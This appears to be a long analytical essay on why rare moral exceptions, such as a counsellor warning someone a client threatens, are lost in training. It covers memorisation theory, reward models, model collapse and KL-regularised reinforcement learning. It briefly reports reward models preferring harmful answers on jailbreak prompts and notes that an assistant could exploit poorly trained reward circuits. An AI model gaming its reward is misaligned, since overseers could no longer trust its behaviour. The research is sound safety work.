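What a model should do with the ones that appear once is the subject of Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* In his model, the data are a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, and some subpopulations are much rarer than others. He measures how far a model has memorised an example by comparing training runs with and without it:

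mem = Pr[correct on the example, trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example, trained without it].

A model memorises an example in this sense if it gets the example right only because the example was in the training set, whether or not it can recite it.

Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a particular subpopulation, and the model can't infer its label from the others. If the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, similar cases will probably turn up again, and memorising the label will help with them. If it is far rarer, memorising the label brings no significant benefit. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these situations, so the model has to memorise both kinds of example or miss the useful ones.

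Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. The expected error of any learning method is at least

(lowest achievable error) + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the method gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

and p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that such a subpopulation appears exactly once in n samples is np(1 − p)^(n−1). So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that have appeared exactly once. A model that gets a singleton wrong will presumably repeat the mistake whenever that subpopulation comes up again, and τ₁ is how often that happens on average.

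Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. (Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.) In this example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, around five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation, and about 17 per cent of the samples are singletons. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of singletons gives an extra error of 8 per cent for a method that fits none of them. Feldman's figure is about 7 per cent, probably because his example has ten possible labels and a random guess is right a tenth of the time. The lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, so failing to memorise singletons would raise the error by almost half.

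Anything that limits memorisation therefore lowers accuracy, mainly on rare cases. Feldman's example is differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model. On a standard set of photographed house numbers, models trained with one such method reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.8 per cent for the same models trained without it. Applied to counselling records, the technique would help keep clients' secrets out of the model's answers, but it would also limit what the model could learn from the one client who made a threat.

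### When an exception looks like a mistake

The theorem is about labels that the rest of the data doesn't predict. A moral exception is harder to learn, because the rest of the data predicts the wrong answer for it. Suppose one preference pair favours warning the woman, among thousands of pairs about case notes that favour discretion. If the model represents them all as the same kind of request, the exception looks like a rater's mistake. Feldman notes that memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary and can do harm when it has plenty of correctly labelled neighbours. So a model that ignored the pair would be treating it as it should treat an error.

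If the model instead represents threats to a third party as their own subpopulation, the same pair is a singleton worth memorising. Feldman says subpopulations depend on the learner's representation and needn't match human categories. A model's chance of learning an exception from one example therefore depends heavily on what it learned beforehand, which for a reward model means during pretraining.

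People who clean datasets can also confuse valid but unusual examples with errors. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, survey research on memorisation and object that it often groups the two together. Methods that stop a model from memorising errors then discard the valid examples too. A developer who drops every preference pair whose label contradicts a model's confident prediction would remove many labelling mistakes, but could also remove the only pairs in which someone's life outweighs keeping a secret.

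### What the theorem leaves out

Feldman's error rate counts every mistake equally, so learning a subpopulation can't lower it by more than that subpopulation's frequency. This is a sensible measure for a bird classifier, but it means that learning an extremely rare case barely lowers the error rate, even when a mistake on that case would be extremely serious.

A dataset of 100,000 pairs might include an exception that comes up once in ten million conversations. Learning it would lower the error rate by at most 0.00001 per cent, which nobody would notice. But if getting it wrong does a million times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, always missing it does as much harm on average as making an ordinary mistake in one out of every ten conversations. Weighted by harm, the exception is one of the most important cases in the dataset.

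It doesn't put the exception into the data, though. The chance that the exception appears even once among 100,000 randomly drawn pairs is about 1 per cent. If it did appear, a model that memorised every example it saw only once would learn the exception along with the worthless examples, because the model couldn't tell them apart. If it didn't appear, the model would have to get the exception from pretraining, or the developer would have to add it on purpose.

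### When a few examples are enough

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorising rare examples can help with more than cases of the same kind, because a model may be able to combine what it has memorised. In the paper's mathematical setup, each example contains a few features, some common and some very rare, and the correct answer is the sum of what each feature contributes. Most examples contain at most one rare feature. If the model already knows what the common features contribute, the rest of the answer is the rare feature's contribution, so a single example is often enough to learn it. The model can then handle combinations of rare features that it has never seen together. Noise in the labels limits this, because every feature learned from one noisy example adds its own error to the sum.

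Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on adding up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that read each digit separately and then combined the results was accurate on combinations it had never seen. A network that took in all three images at once did significantly worse. In a further test, they added handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that had the right design and had memorised the training data could add up two of these characters correctly. A strong penalty on large weights, which stops a network from memorising, made the results much worse.

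A model might learn the counsellor's exception in a similar way. It may have seen one case in which a threat overrode a doctor's duty of confidentiality, and another about what counsellors can tell the police, and it might combine the two. But sums are an easy kind of combination, and in moral cases one fact can reverse the significance of another. A client's plea that nobody be told normally counts in favour of secrecy. If he has just named the day he plans to kill someone, the plea is more likely a sign that he means it. A model that only added up the contributions of each fact would still count the plea in favour of secrecy.

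A 2025 study found that nearly the same number of training examples can teach a language model a distinctive behaviour, whatever the model's size. This is strong evidence that a large training set doesn't necessarily weaken what a model learns from rare examples. It also fits the batch calculation above, in which the number of exceptions mattered rather than their share.

However, a distinctive behaviour is probably easier to learn than a moral exception. If a cue appears nowhere else in the data, no ordinary example teaches the model to respond to it differently, and the model can give it weights of its own. Counselling notes, by contrast, contain many phrases that resemble threats but aren't. Clients say they could kill their boss, describe violent dreams, or talk about what they wanted to do ten years ago. The model has to learn that these don't justify a disclosure and that the plan for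 Saturday does. That takes examples on both sides of several distinctions: whether the client is serious, whether there is an identifiable victim, and whether the danger is near. The number of examples needed may well grow with the number of distinctions.

If pretraining has already taught the model to recognise when somebody is in danger, though, that danger is a distinctive cue for the exception, and a few dozen examples might be enough. An experiment could test this by training one copy of a model on fifty examples of an exception that a fixed phrase always marks, and another copy on fifty examples of an exception that takes judgement to recognise, then comparing how often each applies its exception in new cases that call for it. If the second copy did about as well as the first, models would need little data to learn rare moral exceptions.

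### Rare cases in model-generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by earlier models, and rare cases can be lost each time text is sampled. Suppose each model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and the next model is trained only on its output, in a dataset of the same size. An exception with frequency 1/n has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first dataset, as before. That chance rises to 53 per cent for the second dataset and 73 per cent for the fifth. An exception missing from one dataset is also missing from all later ones, because each model reproduces only what is in its training data.

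Keeping the old data prevents most of this loss, but filtering the new data, a common way to keep bad output out of the training set, can bring it back. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that judge quality by closeness to a narrow set of reference examples. In one simulation, the data came from several clusters of unequal size. In each round, a model fitted the data and generated 300 new examples for the next round. The table gives the smallest cluster's share of the data after 200 rounds.

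| | No filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| New data added to the old | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| New data replaces the old | 10.9% | 0.0% |

Using more examples per round protects a rare group from being lost by chance, but it helps very little if a filter rejects the group every time. When new data replaced old and there was no filter, the smallest cluster disappeared with 100 examples per round but still made up about a fifth of the data with 500. With the filter, its share fell to 1.2 per cent even with 500 examples per round.

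The smallest cluster's share also understates the filter's effect. When new data was added to the old without a filter, the overall spread of the data stayed close to its starting value. With the filter, it fell to 14 per cent of that value, even though the smallest cluster still held 16.9 per cent of the data. A cluster with a fifth of the data is also hardly rare, and an exception with a frequency of 1/10,000 would presumably disappear much sooner.

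Qiao and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a language model. They repeatedly retrained Llama 2 7B on its own news summaries, keeping only the summaries whose wording overlapped most with a reference set of technology articles. On other topics, the model soon did worse than one retrained on randomly selected summaries, and it stayed worse. The test was small and used a single narrow filter, but the same analysis covers best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a scorer keeps the best. If the scorer is a reward model that underrates warnings, it discards the occasional answer telling the counsellor to warn the woman in every round.

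Rare situations can disappear from the training data if a model writes both the prompts and the answers. If it only answers real users' prompts, the rare situations remain but the unusual answers disappear. Losing those answers can be just as bad for a moral exception, because the unusual answer may be the correct one.

Counting rare cases doesn't always reveal that a model has lost some of them. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on small pictures of clothes and accessories, mixing fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of it slightly distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their proper share. The distortion made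 pictures of other things look just enough like bags to be labelled as bags, and it made the actual bags less typical.

In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues made a rare group 5 per cent of the real data and trained each new model on 128 examples, 40 of them real. After six rounds, the core of the rare group had shrunk to less than half its proper share in 26 per cent of runs. When they concentrated the same amount of noise on a quarter of the generated examples, this happened in 52 per cent of runs. A developer could therefore see a steady count of conversations tagged as threats to a third party while borderline threats replaced clear ones like the one in the counsellor's notes.

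## What pairwise preferences leave out

Suppose the counsellor's case does get into the preference data. A rater sees her prompt with two answers, one saying that she may warn the woman and one helping her keep the threat quiet, and picks the first. The dataset now includes the prompt, both answers and a label showing which one the rater picked. It doesn't record that a life was at stake, why the rater preferred that answer, or which of the many differences between the answers decided it.

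### What a comparison records

Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss

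L = −Σ log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)).

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force equal to the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice, so the force never exceeds 1. If the model is equally wrong about a misplaced comma and a death threat, both pairs push equally hard.

If 100,000 pairs include ten exceptions to confidentiality and a reward model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01 percentage points lower than if it had got them right. If it is right on about 75 per cent of pairs overall, chance alone would typically move that figure by 0.14 points from one sample of 100,000 to the next, so nobody would notice the ten errors. They also have little effect on the average loss. If the model scores the wrong answer higher by 3 in all ten pairs, reversing those leads would lower the average loss by only 0.0003. A test set of 1,000 pairs would have about a 90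 per cent chance of containing no such exception.

Real reward models make many ordinary errors, which would make these ten errors hard to notice. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. None of the versions that used only the text reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

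The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference only from how often raters agree. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling error and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the model treats the two corrections as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, which isn't enough to show how often raters agree.

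They also prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Suppose model A gives the counsellor the right advice but writes clumsy emails, and model B does the reverse. One developer cares more about the threat and another cares more about the emails. Both would label every individual comparison the same way, so their datasets are identical. Any fixed method then picks the same model for both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

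This matters because training makes a model better on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the assistant, without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Learning a rule and learning its exception are likely to conflict in this way, because they rely on so many of the same weights.

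To collect the information that choices leave out, researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took them only 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. A chat model trained on the amounts produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained on choices (51.6 per cent against 51.1). It did better when each case counted in proportion to its amount (56.7 against 52.8) but worse on matters of style (55.6 against 66.7).

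So comparisons omit information that labellers can supply, but these labellers were judging everyday chats. In the paper's example of a high amount, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. The experiment doesn't show whether labellers would assign the right amount to a rare moral exception, and they can't assign any amount to one they never see.

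### When raters disagree

A dataset usually pools the choices of many raters, and the reward model is trained without information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or the instructions they followed.

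They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth +10 to each poor student and −1 to each rich one, and 80 per cent are rich. Mentioning it is then worth +1.2 on average, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 below leaving it out. The scores would be the same if mentioning it were worth +1,000 to each poor student.

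With more than two answers, the pooled scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set A of possible answers, the Borda count of answer a is

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the answers exactly by this count. The ranking matches the one by average value if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. In general it doesn't, and no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

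Pairwise preferences can turn a strong minority objection into a weak preference for the other side. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the example of a 60/40 split among raters. Suppose raters split that way in favour of reporting the patient with an infectious disease who refuses consent, and the 40 per cent regard the report as a serious betrayal. The reward model scores reporting only 0.4 higher than not reporting, the same as if every rater had found it a close call. An assistant trained to maximise the score will still tend to recommend reporting, because reporting scores higher.

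With enough data, a pooled reward model produces a large gap between two options' scores when people are unanimous and no gap when they are evenly split, so Gârbacea goes a little too far in also saying that it can't distinguish these cases. But the scores can't distinguish a group split into two passionate camps from a group that hardly cares. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

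They tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving), and how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful answer on harmless prompts.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
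|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where raters disagree. In the better of two versions, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4 per cent, with 66.2 per cent agreement on helpfulness.

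This wouldn't help with the counsellor's case, because the ranges are meant to capture disagreement among raters, not a shortage of data.

The two problems can merge if the reward model represents the counsellor's notes the same way whether or not they contain a threat. The threat then works like hidden context, because it changes the rater's choice but not the model's representation. If 1 in 10,000 pairs about such notes favours disclosure, the model will eventually score secrecy ln(9,999) ≈ 9.2 higher in all of them, including the one where someone's life is at risk. This happens even though the raters all agree with one another, because the model pools their choices from cases with and without a threat.

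### Which difference decided the choice

Even with a single rater, a choice between two answers doesn't reveal the reason for it. In ordinary pairs about case notes, the better answer protects the client, does what the counsellor asked, sounds calm and professional, and doesn't mention the police. These features are confounded, meaning they occur together so consistently that we can't tell from the labels which one the rater cared about. A reward model that simply penalised any mention of the police would do well on these pairs.

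In the exceptions, the features no longer appear together. When a client plans a killing, the right answer might mention the police and might not do what the counsellor asked. Ten exceptions in 100,000 pairs could therefore contain most of the evidence about the rule's purpose, even though they barely affect accuracy.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what models infer when a value and a surface feature always appear together in a user's choices. Each prompt showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always pick the option that avoided harm and used formal language over the one that served justice and used informal language. The final question swapped the styles, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language. The values came from the philosopher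 W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and a psychological theory of basic values.

Across nine models, predictions followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Individual models ranged from 23 to 40 per cent. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, and explicitly telling them to go by the value raised it only to 33 per cent. Results varied by value, with tradition reaching 51 per cent.

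These numbers don't show that post-training teaches style instead of values. The models learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and no model was newer than April 2025. The examples also fit both explanations equally well, so predicting by style isn't strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that people's values don't always guide their choices, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. The low score after explicit instructions is harder to excuse. The models did well when told which values the options embodied, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

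*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, including two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges, could pick the answer that suited a described user. When the user's values favoured one answer and the user's preferred style favoured the other, the models leaned toward style. The best model was right about 75 per cent of the time when it saw the user's full profile, which had around 200 statements about values, and over 99 per cent of the time when it saw only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly in that setting. Still, the gap suggests that a model can use a fact well when it appears alone but miss it among many others.

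### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also directly measured how much reward models rely on surface features. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared four reward models' preferences with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness.

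The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have turned slight tendencies in the data into strong preferences.

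A preference for vague replies could be a problem in the counsellor's case. A vague reply saying that confidentiality is complex and that she might consult her professional guidelines could beat one that tells her plainly she may warn the woman. This is a guess, since Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on research questions about language processing, not on moral advice.

The closest measured case to an exception comes from RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its hard items, the wrong answer has the more attractive style, so a cue that usually helps is misleading. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on these items. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares an ordinary reward model, one retrained to reduce its style bias, and one trained on data reweighted by length alone.

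| Reward model | Easy items | Normal items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Retrained to reduce style bias | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The ordinary model follows the cue, so it does very well when the cue is right and worse than chance when the cue is wrong. Reweighting by length mostly reverses the bias. Neither change improved accuracy on the normal items, where style doesn't help, so neither seems to have made the model better at judging content. If a developer corrected a bias toward secrecy just as crudely, the model might recommend disclosure too often.

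More targeted corrections work somewhat better. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. This cut the models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and barely changed their scores on a general benchmark. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

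Benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, for surface features that predict the label. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. A reward model could get those items right by recognising an apology, without understanding the danger. In the counsellor's case, an apology and a refusal to discuss the client would leave the woman without a warning.

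### What the reward model already believes

Because the comparisons leave many questions unsettled, a reward model's scores depend heavily on what it learned before seeing them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used ten reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma models did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

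The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same preference data and settings. In a run on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another team's reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

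An exception learned in pretraining could last in the same way, but so could a value the developer doesn't share, or a habit from fiction, where counsellors might agonise over secrets more often than they consult the law. A reward model could also lose an inherited exception even if none of the training pairs involve it. The 100,000 pairs that narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma were general preference data, not specifically about love and freedom. Thousands of ordinary pairs that reward discretion could likewise weaken an inherited exception that favours disclosure.

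The study measured single words, so it doesn't show whether two reward models would rank the replies to the counsellor differently. But the researchers saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps. Scoring both replies with every copy would show whether training removed a preference for warning.

### Do rare preferences have circuits of their own?

An inherited exception would be easier to protect if developers could find it inside the model. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes that reward models have distinct circuits, or groups of neurons that work together, for rare kinds of preference. Because these circuits get little training, their scores would be unreliable, and an assistant could learn to exploit them. Liu suggests finding the neurons that respond more to rare cases than to common ones, checking that changing their activity changes the score, and then training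 them on extra examples.

Liu gives a formula for an upper limit on the error in rare cases. One term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rare examples, so going from ten examples to a thousand would cut that term to a tenth. But the paper doesn't prove the formula or report any experiments, so the existence of these circuits is a conjecture.

The conjecture builds on research into rare words. In an earlier paper, *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) studied the older language models GPT-2 XL and Pythia and found that predicting rare tokens takes extra neurons that common tokens don't need. These neurons were scattered through the network rather than grouped into modules. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) likewise found no sign that the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, sends rare tokens along a special route. This is decent evidence that some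 neurons specialise in rare tokens. But those tokens are rare regardless of context, and the counsellor's notes could describe a rare situation entirely in common words.

Evidence from reward models themselves is about safety in general. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) split the internal activity of two small reward models into 16,384 features and identified 32 related to safety. They used these features to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly. Reversing the labels on a small share of those pairs made newly trained models much worse at judging safety but hardly affected their judgement of ordinary chat. So a reward model's judgement of safety can be partly separate from its other judgements. But safety was the main subject of the roughly 102,000 pairs these models trained on, so it was not a rare case.

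There is also a reason to expect the opposite of Liu's proposal. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks tend to give dedicated neurons to features that are both frequent and important during training, while other features share neurons. Exceptions are rare, and even one that many lives depend on isn't important during training, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the stakes. On this view, the exception would probably share its neurons with the rule.

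Researchers could test the two views by training reward models on the same exception at several frequencies and then switching off the neurons that respond most to it. If the exception has its own circuit, the model should fail on the exception but still follow the rule. If the exception and the rule share neurons, the model should get worse at both.

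## How reinforcement learning concentrates answers

Suppose the reward model gets the exception right and gives a higher score to a reply saying the counsellor may warn the woman than to one that helps the counsellor keep the threat secret. The assistant still has to learn from those scores through reinforcement learning, which usually makes its answers less varied. Much of this loss of variety comes from the training objective and would occur even with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

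### What the training aims for

RLHF favours high-scoring answers but subtracts a KL penalty, which holds the assistant close to a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. For a single prompt, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

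where both averages are over the assistant's own answers. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference model. Collecting the terms gives

−β E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z(x) turns that product into a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. The objective is now a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the assistant and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is

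π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this known result to compare any two answers. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

log[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

The reward gap shifts the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so a small gap in reward can produce an enormous gap in probability. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as commonly used.

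Suppose that in the counsellor's case the reference model advises a warning in 1 per cent of its replies and secrecy in the other 99 per cent. With β = 0.1, training makes the warning the more likely reply once it scores more than 0.46 (β times ln 99) above secrecy. If it scores 1 above, warnings rise to 99.6 per cent of replies. But if the reward model wrongly scores secrecy 1 above the warning, warnings fall to about one reply in two million.

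If the two replies get the same score, the reward term disappears and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any β, so the warning still makes up 1 per cent of the replies. Training never increases the probability of an unlikely answer relative to a likely one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds for the forward KL penalty, which some developers use in the hope of getting more varied answers. Equal scores are common in subjects like mathematics, where a grader gives every correct answer a 1.

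The optimum isn't always a single answer, despite the paper's title. With a larger β it can cover several good answers, but it then also gives more probability to bad ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Those probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

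### Collapse before the optimum

Real training can concentrate answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The formula predicts that the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s.

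Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In a simplified model without a KL penalty, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the commoner one gets a bigger push because the assistant produces it more often. It then becomes commoner still.

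Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong. Once bad answers have nearly disappeared, the average reward is close to the reward for a good answer, so the advantages shrink and the drift slows. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward its original value, though a weak penalty may do so very slowly.

One proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. In a grid puzzle with four equally good regions, the standard method settled on one, while the corrected method found all four. In theory, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. This works better for finding new molecules than for giving moral advice, because a model choosing between a right reply and a wrong one with half the reward would still give the wrong one a third of the time.

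### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The same formula shows how reinforcement learning can nearly eliminate a minority view. Raters split 60/40 in favour of reporting when the patient refuses consent, which put reporting only 0.4 ahead in the reward model's scores. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^10 ≈ 57.7 to 1, so the assistant recommends reporting in about 98 per cent of its replies.

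Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers. If a share p(y) of raters prefers answer y, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β).

They say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies their formula to two answers that start out equally likely and gives the majority answer's share of the assistant's replies.

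| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues treat this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Pooled comparisons rank the answers by Borda count. They show that an assistant with a small β then gives the top-ranked answer nearly all the time, however narrow its lead.

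A larger β would reduce this amplification but give the reference model more influence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this influence can distort the result even when β is 1 and the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With two possible answers, the assistant's probability of giving each one is then proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it times the share of raters who prefer it. If 60 per cent of raters favour reporting but the reference model recommends it only 1 per cent of the time, the trained assistant recommends it about 1.5 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model is so lopsided that the assistant almost never gives the answer one side prefers.

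To see how unevenly reference models divide probability, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and with OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta. The reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model was more evenly divided. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability falls with every extra word. This makes the finding less worrying for moral advice. An assistant can recommend reporting the disease in thousands of different wordings, and their total probability may be substantial even if each one is very unlikely.

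Amplifying the majority is also sometimes right. Suppose 80 per cent of raters choose the warning in the counsellor's case, and the other 20 per cent miss the threat because they read too fast. An assistant that matched the raters would help hide the threat in one reply out of five. An assistant trained with β = 0.1 would do so in about one reply in a million. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagree 37 per cent of the time and much of the disagreement may be random error. Concentration suppresses real minority views, but it also removes mistakes about exceptions on which careful raters would agree.

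### A bias toward typical answers

Raters may also prefer an answer just because it is the kind they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology that people like familiar text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, ε is noise, and α measures the bias. The probability that a pretrained model gives an answer stands in for how typical it is.

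The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so differences in rated correctness could not explain a link between helpfulness and typicality. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one pretrained model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another (GLM 4.5). Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or detail, so some of the link may reflect real quality.

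Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

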